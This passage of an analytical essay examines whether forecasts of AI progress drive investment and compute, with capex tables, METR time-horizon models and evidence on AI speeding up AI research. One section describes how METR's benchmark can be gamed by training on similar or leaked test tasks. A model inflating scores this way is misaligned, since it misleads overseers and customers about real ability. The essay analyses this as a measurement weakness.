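Lu then assumes that efficiency doubles at a steady rate while the supply of energy and equipment stays constant. Under Lu's formula, the part of the loss above the floor falls by 14% in ten years if efficiency never improves, by 25% if it doubles every two years, and by 31% if it doubles every 16 months. The formula adds up all the computing done over the ten years as if it had gone into one model. This overstates the reduction in the case without improvement, since a company that trained a new model each year with the same energy and efficiency would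 get no reduction.

Lu concludes that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. That follows if resources are constant, but companies have increased them rapidly, and more spending can substitute for efficiency gains as long as someone is willing to pay. Lu's argument becomes stronger as budgets approach the limit of what companies can afford.

Lu also acknowledges that AI has no single accepted pace. One measure of image-recognition algorithms doubled every 16 months, while the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years, halving about every three months. These measure different things, so neither can serve as a common target. Lu also doesn't show that an expected rate of improvement has changed what any AI company or supplier did. Chip suppliers could prepare for the roadmap because it gave specifications and dates. An AI company can use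 a scaling law to work out how much compute it needs for a lower loss, but a supplier deciding whether to build a factory also has to know how many chips its customers will order, and when.

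## Does money follow forecasts of AI progress?

A forecast of AI progress could come true because it attracts money. For this to happen, investors who believe the forecast must pay for compute, the compute must produce better models, and those models must make the forecast look correct, so that more people invest.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a "reinforcing cycle" in which investment paid for better computers, which produced more capable AI, which attracted users and further investment. The hardware of the leading AI supercomputer cost about $200 million in 2019 and $7 billion in March 2025. But the investors in this cycle respond to models that already work and customers who already use them, not to forecasts. For a forecast to be self-fulfilling, companies must also spend money because of progress they expect but have not yet seen.

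### Do investors rely on forecasts?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers and investors came to trust scaling laws because the laws held while models grew about a million-fold. As a sign that such improvement does not always pay, it notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though the model had improved as scaling laws predicted. The report does not connect any particular budget with a scaling law.

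*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) quotes Meta telling investors in October 2026 that Muse, its new AI assistant, takes a lot of compute to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Meta said Muse would be highly profitable if efficiency kept improving quickly for a few more years, which it considered "highly likely". Meta was using an expected trend to justify spending money before the product paid for itself, much as Robert Noyce did when he priced chips below cost. Such spending can also help the trend continue, because a company with more users has more to gain from finding savings.

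### Did spending follow the scaling laws, ChatGPT or revenue?

If scaling laws persuaded companies to invest, spending should have jumped soon after researchers published them. The figures below come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*. Hyperscalers are companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that run very large data centres. Capital expenditure is what they spend on buildings, chips and other lasting equipment.

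| Year | Capital spending | Change from previous year | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | | Scaling laws for language models (January) |
| 2021 | $131 billion | +35% | |
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | Corrected scaling laws (March), ChatGPT (November) |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | GPT-4 (March) |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | |
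| 2027 (forecast) | About $1.1 trillion | +42% | |

The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the last months of the year. The totals also cover things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Growth in spending slowed in the three years after the first scaling laws appeared. AI developers did build very large models because of these laws, but training one model then cost too little to affect spending totals of more than $100 billion.

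ChatGPT's release fits the timing of the spending better, though with a delay. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* shows that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, raised its capital spending by 45% in 2023. Amazon's cloud business and Meta cut theirs that year, and Google's did not accelerate until 2024, when it rose by 63%. Part of the delay was the time it takes to order equipment and build data centres. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales grew more than fourfold in 2023, so spending on AI probably rose sooner than the totals suggest.

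Epoch AI attributes the investment boom to the hundreds of millions of users and billions of dollars in revenue that language models soon attracted. But capital spending rose by $87 billion in 2024, far more than AI models were earning, so companies were investing in the expectation of later sales. ChatGPT had already shown that people wanted the product, so companies could expect those sales without relying on a scaling law. The scaling laws had been public for almost three years when ChatGPT came out, without any visible effect on these budgets.

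The later growth in spending was very regular. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* found growth of about 70% a year and extended the trend to $770 billion for five companies in 2026. Company statements and analysts' projections pointed to slower growth. In late October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the likely total for five tech giants at up to $828 billion. The extrapolation was more accurate than the companies' first statements. This is weak evidence against self-fulfilment. Companies trying to stay on the trend would have planned for it from the start, but they might still have given investors cautious figures, as companies often do.

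Microsoft also departed from the trend for a while in late 2024, when it slowed data-centre construction, gave up leases on gigawatts of capacity and told investors that its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that guidance a quarter later. The company was renegotiating its relationship with OpenAI at the time, so the pause may have had little to do with its view of AI progress.

### Customers and competitors

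The companies say they are spending to meet demand. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October 2026. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Google's cloud revenue more than doubled and that revenue from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, grew by 48%. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. A company that can rent out every chip it installs has good reason to install more, whatever it believes about future models.

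However, some of this demand depends on expectations. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) describes a survey of 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut their AI budget and 73% expected to raise it, although many expected to wait years for a payoff. Cloud companies can therefore be responding to real orders from customers who are acting on a forecast.

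Rivalry is the other main explanation for the spending. The investment manager Todd Schoenberger, quoted in CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), thinks the companies are trying to "one-up each other". This seems most plausible for Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has promised "industry-leading levels of compute". Unlike the others, Meta has no large cloud business whose customers help pay for its data centres.

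Because companies compete, a forecast that convinces only some of them can also affect what the others spend. A company that doubts AI will keep improving may still invest, because if it is wrong, competitors that believed the forecast will be far ahead. It then behaves like the "trackers" in Palacio-Vera's model, who act as they expect others to act.

Shareholders have become less willing to pay for a forecast alone. Ken Gawrelski, an analyst at Wells Fargo quoted in NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*, said in July 2026 that investors had cared 12 to 18 months earlier about how much a company could spend and build, but now wanted to see a return. Microsoft gained $450 billion in market value in one day after reporting its fastest cloud growth in four years. Meta's shares fell by nearly 8% that day after it reported a weak sales forecast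 and almost $700 billion in future spending commitments.

### From money to compute

The step from money to compute is the easiest to check. From company filings, Epoch AI calculates that the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew by 72% a year from mid-2023 to the end of 2025. With Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure of 41% a year for the gain in speed per dollar, the companies could buy

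1.72 × 1.41 ≈ 2.4

times as much computing power each year as the year before. The actual figure for all AI chips sold is about 2.5 times, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The match is only approximate, since the spending also covers buildings and other companies buy chips too, but it leaves little doubt that the money became compute.

More compute lowers a model's error, as scaling laws describe. But investors mostly see revenue and test scores, and a test score can rise without an equal gain in usefulness.

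### When a measure becomes a target

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. According to the online essay *How to game the METR plot*, METR's graph of time horizons has probably influenced significant investment decisions, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

In 2025 the best models had time horizons of one to four hours, and METR's test had only 14 tasks of that length. Most of these tasks involved cybersecurity contests or machine-learning engineering, and their descriptions were public, so a company could write or buy similar tasks and train its model on them. Solving two more of the 14 would raise the model's success rate in this range by 14 percentage points.

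A small rise in a model's overall score can greatly lengthen its time horizon. A commenter on the essay compares OpenAI's o3, which scored 66%, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 75% and had a time horizon about three times as long. METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve to a model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The tasks range from seconds to many hours, so a few more successes on long tasks raise the estimate substantially.

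A METR employee replied that the exponential trend also appears with other reasonable types of curve. But one of the measure's original developers agreed that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people overrate it.

AI companies have commercial reasons to train models in the skills METR tests, so they need not be trying to improve their position on its graph. OpenAI, for example, has said that it targets these skills for its coding models. This training does make models better at the work the test covers, but they may not have improved as much at everything else. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which an AI agent wrote working code, but people had to put significant effort into its documentation, formatting and quality before they could use it. They also warn that developers may train models on the test questions themselves, and that most do not track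 or disclose this.

Suppose that a company trains its model for the tasks in a popular test, the model's score rises, and investors take this as evidence that the general forecast is correct. They will give the company more money, which it can use to train for the test again. Scores can then keep following the forecast for some time even though useful ability is growing more slowly. Customers limit this effect because they stop paying for a model that does not help them, but they may take years to find out that it does not.

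### The "Situational Awareness" fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, built an investment fund on a forecast of AI progress. His 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* extrapolated trends in compute and algorithmic progress to argue that artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people across most work, could arrive by 2027. The essay gained a following among investors and policymakers, according to The Business Times' *Rise and fall of Situational Awareness*. He named the fund after the essay and invested in companies that would profit from AI infrastructure, including chip and memory makers, cloud providers and power companies. Other investors searched the fund's quarterly filings for clues about what to buy, so his forecast probably influenced more money than the fund held.

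The fund started with less than $1 billion and had reportedly reached about $45 billion by the beginning of July 2026, according to Financial Express' *‘Very expensive scars’*. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B* gives a lower figure, $20–24 billion before the fund sold its holdings, and that may already reflect some of July's losses. The same article also reports a 439% return after fees up to 30 June.

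Aschenbrenner had borrowed heavily to make these bets. Borrowing increases gains, but it can ruin an investor whose forecast is right in the long run. Someone who borrows a dollar for each dollar of their own loses everything if the shares halve, even if they recover the next month. In July several of the fund's main investments fell by half or more, its bets against software companies also lost money, and its lenders demanded more security for their loans. On 30 July the fund, which had lost 67% in a month, sold a large part of its portfolio, much of it to the investment firm Citadel.

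In a letter to investors, Aschenbrenner called the collapse "essentially similar to a bank run". Selling pressure grew on shares that people associated with the fund, which weakened the fund further. This resembles Merton's example of the bank in 1932, except that that bank was sound before the rumour started, whereas the fund's debts had made it vulnerable.

The fund shows that a forecast can move share prices, but share prices affect AI progress only indirectly. When a fund buys existing shares, the money goes to the seller, not the company. A higher share price helps the company only if the company then issues new shares or can borrow more cheaply. The fund also invested directly in Anthropic and the chip start-up MatX, but even $45 billion is only about 6% of what the hyperscalers are spending in 2026.

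July was also a small test of whether spending depends on investors' confidence, because the fund's debts worsened the fall in AI shares for reasons unrelated to the technology. Companies did not cut their spending plans, and Amazon raised its plan for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion on the day the fund sold its portfolio. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had raised its plan the week before, Meta raised the lower end of its range, and Microsoft kept to its forecast. However, the test lasted only a few weeks because confidence soon returned. *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the fund itself had made a new $400 million bet by early August.

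### Construction times and investors' caution

Even investors who believe a forecast rarely commit all the money at once. Epoch AI argues that they will increase spending in steps, perhaps tenfold each time, and check the returns before each new step. The returns are very uncertain, and spending a thousand times too much would be ruinous. When Sam Altman of OpenAI tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief.

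Each step also takes longer than the last, because larger amounts of compute require things that nobody has built yet:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Waiting time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
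| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the wait. At the time of this estimate, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a developer would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but the longer waits would delay this to about 2035. The loop from forecast to confirmation would therefore take longer even if nobody lost confidence.

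The estimate is rough, and companies can sometimes build much faster. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days. Epoch AI also points out that investors could decide sooner if they had tests that reliably predicted economic value. This makes the weaknesses of METR's measure more important, because investors who trust a test score don't have to wait for sales. So far spending has not shown the expected slowdown, and it grew faster in 2026 than in 2025. But the forecasts Vanguard collected level off at $1.1–1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030.

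### The sell-off of late 2026

A longer test began in October 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, reached a record on 6 October and then fell. At the end of the month, Alphabet's earnings disappointed investors and its shares fell almost 13% in one day, their worst day ever. On 25 November the Nasdaq-100, which covers the largest companies on the exchange, was briefly 20% below its October record, and an index of chip makers was 43% below its June peak. Anthropic, which had gone public the week before at $83 a share, traded as low as $73.85. The sell-off continued into December.

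Spending plans had hardly changed by the end of October, as Fitzgerald's figures show (in billions of dollars):

| Company | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 135 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 92 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 72 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 118 | Over 140 | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 416 | Over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

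Microsoft's reduction came from suppliers' late deliveries, not a change of mind. *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all signalled they would keep investing despite investors' doubts. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Google expects a significant increase. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (LaC News24, 2026).

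Confidence may still matter, because the companies announced these plans before the sharp falls of late November and will not report results again until early 2027. Their existing commitments also prevent them from stopping quickly. Google alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases by the end of September. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020.

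Investors' confidence also matters more now than when the boom started, because companies rely more on lenders, who must also believe in their plans. In 2023 the largest companies could pay for their data centres from their own profits. By the third quarter of 2026, free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Over the previous 12 months it came to $62 billion for the four companies together, 70% less than a year earlier. Five large companies, including Oracle, issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

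S&P Global (2026) expects investment cycles to turn when the return on the next project no longer exceeds the cost of financing it. Smaller companies that rent out AI chips are closest to this point. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the yield on one set of bonds from CoreWeave, the best known of these companies, had risen to almost 18%. At that rate, a data centre built with $1 billion of debt has to earn almost $180 million a year to cover the interest. A loss of confidence can cause the failure that lenders fear, because a company that could repay its debts at 8% interest may be unable to at 18%.

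The economist Tyler Cowen argued in The Free Press after the July losses that a crash would not stop AI. Amazon, eBay and Google kept growing after the dot-com bubble burst, and he thinks the pace of AI progress will depend more on the technology itself than on anything else. Bengio and colleagues expect companies to cut spending sharply if AI investments fail to earn enough revenue, which would substantially slow the fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Both views could be right if belief in AI progress only speeds up progress that would happen anyway.

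### When forecasts provoke resistance

Forecasts of rapid AI progress also reach people who want to prevent it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down, and other industry leaders agreed. AI and chip shares fell worldwide, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). That month, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. The bill had not become law when Reason reported on it in November.

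The bill is a reaction to a forecast, since it would ban a technology that does not yet exist. If it passed, it could make forecasts of superintelligence self-defeating. Other political risks have less to do with forecasts. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections would lead to tougher AI regulation and more obstacles to building data centres, but many of those obstacles affect data centres that companies are already planning.

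Progress that makes AI cheaper can also frighten investors. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a lower-cost model, and AI shares fell. If developers need fewer chips for the same result, chip makers may sell less, although lower prices could eventually attract enough customers to offset the loss. A forecast of rapid algorithmic progress might therefore reduce investment in compute.

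None of these reactions had clearly reduced the largest companies' spending by the end of October. Fitzgerald expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry makes a serious effort to slow down. After Amodei's call in September, chip shares recovered within about a week, when Meta's Muse became a hit with users.

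## How much of AI progress depends on spending that keeps growing?

If investors stopped expecting progress, AI companies would still have their chips and researchers, but they could no longer buy several times as much compute each year. Progress would then depend largely on better algorithms, which give the same result with less compute. If algorithms kept improving at today's rate, AI would advance roughly half as fast as it does now. But it would slow down far more if algorithms improve only because researchers have more compute for experiments every year.

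A company with a fixed budget would still get somewhat more compute each year as chips improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts this gain at about 1.3-fold a year. That is a little below Del Sozzo and colleagues' figure for Nvidia's chips and far below the roughly fivefold yearly growth in training compute.

### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress by measuring how much models have improved, subtracting the part that extra training compute explains, and attributing the rest to better methods. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate productivity growth. This remainder includes any error in the compute figures and can also include other changes, such as better training data.

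*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that took different tests. It estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer needs only a sixth of the compute to match the previous year's result. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), found a gain of about threefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

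If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the combined effect is like 30 times as much compute. Algorithms then account for 53% of the growth on a log scale, or 41% if they improve only threefold. The online essay *My picture of the present in AI* gives a higher guess, perhaps 60–80%.

Older fields also gained a lot from algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) cites a 2013 survey by Grace, which found that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware in chess and Go programs, physics simulations and several kinds of mathematical problem. Grace considered the figures optimistic because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast and easy to measure. Hardware was improving quickly in all these fields, so their history does not show how much algorithms would improve without more compute.

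### Why better methods may need more compute

Researchers have to test new training methods by training models, and a method that helps a small model may not help a large one. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an estimate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. For one calculation, it assumes that training takes only about a tenth of a company's research and development compute. A company that stopped buying chips would therefore limit its experiments as well as the size of its models.

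Some methods also save more compute in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found large effects of this kind for two changes: the switch from LSTMs, an older design of language model, to the transformer, which current models use, and the 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training text. Developers using the most compute gained a factor of tens of thousands in efficiency from better algorithms, while developers of small models gained not much more from better algorithms than from better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could make it harder both to discover better methods and to benefit from them.

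*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case. The usual model multiplies algorithmic quality A by training compute T to get capability C. The alternative is

C = min(A, T) · T

Suppose that A and T are both 10, so that capability is 100. If researchers raise A to 1,000 while compute, T, stays at 10, capability is still 100. Once compute reaches 100, capability rises to 10,000. A company in this position could make a large advance in algorithms and see almost none of the benefit until it bought more chips.

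It is uncertain how closely real algorithms resemble this case. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online reply to the finding, objects that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six methods individually. It lists many others that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot used in their models. One is to divide a model into hundreds of specialised parts and use only a few of them for each token.

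The dependence on scale may also result from the spending itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large models because their companies were building larger models. If compute had stayed constant, they might have looked for and found more efficiency gains in small models. In that case, past data overstate how much algorithmic progress would slow if investment stopped growing.

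### A model of a compute slowdown

Whitfill and colleagues calculate how a slowdown in compute would affect time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task a model can complete. They assume that a model's time horizon Y depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and that

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

All growth rates here are logarithmic. The constant s is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when compute rises by 1%.

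Algorithms improve through experiments, which take compute E. In the model, each further improvement can require more experiments than the last, much as each doubling of transistor density took more research. After a period of adjustment, this gives

growth of A = k × growth of E

where k is another constant. If a company always divides its compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, C and E grow at the same rate. Time horizons then grow in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute eventually halves the growth rate of time horizons. This is a much larger effect than if algorithms improved on their own.

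To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used the same methods but different amounts of compute. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with compute in a nearly straight line, with a similar slope in both families. They estimate s at about 0.45, so ten times the compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long if the methods stay the same. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they do not regard the test as decisive. The same data imply algorithmic progress of about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% range from 2-fold to 37-fold.

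They then applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which its compute grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029, and 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies. Delays are longer for more demanding milestones because AI is further from reaching them when compute growth slows. If the flattening for the largest models is real, the delay for week-long tasks is seven years instead of two.

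OpenAI's later plans also imply slower growth. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* describes a 2026 memo in which OpenAI told investors that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2025 and expected to have a little over 10 in 2027 and about 30 in 2030. If we round the 2027 figure to 10, capacity would grow about 2.3-fold a year until 2027 and about 1.4-fold a year from then until 2030. Compute would grow faster than capacity because newer chips do more computation per watt.

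The table compares this model with the assumption that algorithms improve regardless of compute. The rough calculation starts from fivefold yearly growth in compute and gives the remaining pace of progress, measured in doublings, as a percentage of today's pace.

| Assumption about algorithms | Spending stays constant (compute grows 1.3-fold a year) | Compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| They improve sixfold a year regardless | 60% | 53% |
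| They improve threefold a year regardless | 50% | 41% |
| They improve in proportion to the growth of compute | 16% in the long run | Falls toward zero |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the only limit on research, so more or better researchers make no difference. They acknowledge that this assumption rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without additional chips. Another version of their model includes the growth of OpenAI's staff, at 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by 45% instead of 50%, but the model still does not include AI doing the work of researchers.

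Companies could also shift spending to algorithms if chips became harder to get. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) predicted that limits on compute would slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, but that this shift would partly make up for it.

Progress has been faster than the trend that Whitfill and colleagues extended. METR's 2025 paper estimated that OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes and that time horizons doubled every 218 days. At that rate, a model would reach 12 hours in mid-2027. Cotra reported a model with a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, though with a wide margin of error. If time horizons grow in proportion to compute, compute growth should have sped up too, but evidence from AI companies suggests that this is not the main reason progress has been faster.

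### What the companies report

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. According to IT之家, he disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, many with far fewer. Kaplan said public estimates of training compute had typically been too high. If so, outsiders who estimated algorithmic progress by subtracting compute's contribution from total progress have underestimated it for these models, because they subtracted the contribution of compute that Anthropic did not use.

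But the research behind a small final training run can still be expensive. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, and it partly explains why Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index despite having almost the same pretraining loss.

Google DeepMind's model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on an internal index based on 92 tests, and the company attributed this to more investment and computing capacity, not to AI speeding up research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the company's October report on the model. The index had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before, but this 30% increase was not statistically significant.

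The report also drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, and staff delegated 11.9% of code changes entirely to AI agents in September, up from 7.5% in April. People still had to edit about 88% of changes, choose research directions and find out why training runs went wrong. The company found no significant speedup in research as a whole.

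Google's leaders have given a different account in interviews. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who heads Google DeepMind, said in November that AI's contribution to its own development was driving the recent leap in capabilities (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). Google has released several more models since Argon, so the effect may have grown. But the October report measured the pace of progress, whereas an executive has an interest in making the company sound advanced.

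The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that Anthropic's models had improved on its capability index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

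This finding rules out one explanation of the acceleration that people had suggested earlier in the year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had warned that the jump in capability with Claude Mythos might reflect an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute. However, METR did not find that Anthropic could have progressed without more compute. Compute growth at its old rate could still account for much of the old pace of progress, with something else causing the acceleration.

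METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, although other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes METR's broader judgement that the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The study covered well-specified tasks, and progress on less clearly defined tasks may have been slower. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional (republished in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

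Outsiders cannot check the result properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the removal, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

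OpenAI's account falls between those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the faster fall in its models' loss to research, compute and, to a small extent, automation. OpenAI also says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

The companies may differ because AI helps some of them more with their research. *My picture of the present in AI* suggested that Google DeepMind's models were worse at coding and so probably sped up its research less. The companies also used different indexes and periods, and each controlled what it disclosed. Overall, the evidence suggests that better methods now contribute at least as much as larger training runs, but none of it comes from a company whose compute had stopped growing.

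In August 2026, OpenAI slowed its scaling to improve safety. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, the company paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It still released the much stronger GPT-6.2 models in November, but the slowdown was brief, and OpenAI may have done much of the work on those models beforehand.

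### When AI speeds up AI research

AI that helps researchers build better AI creates a feedback loop, but not a self-fulfilling forecast. A coding agent saves an engineer time whether or not the engineer expects AI progress to continue. In the amplification model, this raises b, the growth that occurs without any response to a forecast. Belief in a forecast affects this loop only if it changes how much companies spend on AI-assisted research or how willing they are to let AI do the work.

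AI has raised research productivity much less than it has raised the amount of code written. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used standard economic models to calculate that the eightfold increase implies researchers were more than twice as productive, assuming the code was as good as before. Some of his colleagues disagree with his note. In a METR (2026) survey, people reported that AI tools made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures, perhaps because they knew of studies in which people overestimated how much AI helped them.

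*My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research work, research also needs compute for experiments, and algorithms are only one source of progress. METR later found a considerably higher figure for Anthropic, so either AI became much more useful during 2026 or these limits mattered less than the essay assumed.

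Whether AI systems doing research could make up for a halt in compute growth depends on how well their work can replace experiments. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI that gives research labour a weight of about two thirds in algorithmic progress and compute for experiments a weight of one third. On that estimate, if compute stopped growing fivefold a year, effective research labour would have to grow an extra 2.2-fold a year to keep algorithms improving as fast. AI might provide that much. But the calculation assumes that labour can replace compute without limit, and a thousand AI researchers may achieve little if they all have to wait for the same chips. They also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments and customers.

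METR saw no significant bottleneck that would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the study. This finding applies to a company whose compute is growing rapidly. OpenAI estimated in its memo that Anthropic's compute would grow from 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 7 or 8 in 2027.

Companies can cover some of this spending with revenue instead of investors' money. Mowshowitz's *AI #167* reported in spring 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $44 billion. If investors lost confidence but customers kept paying, Anthropic could still fund a good deal of research, though probably not compute that grows several-fold every year.

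### Chip controls as a partial test

American export controls limit the advanced AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, but they don't make Chinese developers or investors doubt that AI will progress. The controls are therefore a partial natural experiment on how much progress depends on compute, though they don't test the effect of belief.

Models with downloadable weights, the best of which are Chinese, have a short measured lag behind closed models. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models in early December. Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Both comparisons leave out stronger models that American companies have not released, so the real lag behind the frontier is longer.

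A short lag is compatible with a large shortage of compute. If more compute and better algorithms together improve AI each year as much as a 30-fold increase in compute would, a developer with the same methods but a tenth of the compute is about eight months behind. One with a little under half the compute is about three months behind. The lag would be longer if American companies kept their best methods secret, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests they might, and shorter if Chinese developers found better ones. The efficient methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot have published suggest that a shortage of chips can encourage developers to look for better methods.

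Chinese companies also have more compute than the controls are meant to allow. *AI #167* puts the Nvidia chips smuggled into China at about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. They can also train their models on the answers that American models give, a technique called distillation. A Chinese company that does this benefits from the compute used to build the American model, so its progress would probably slow if American spending stopped growing.

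Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to this computing power.

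## Which forecasts of AI capability have been most accurate?

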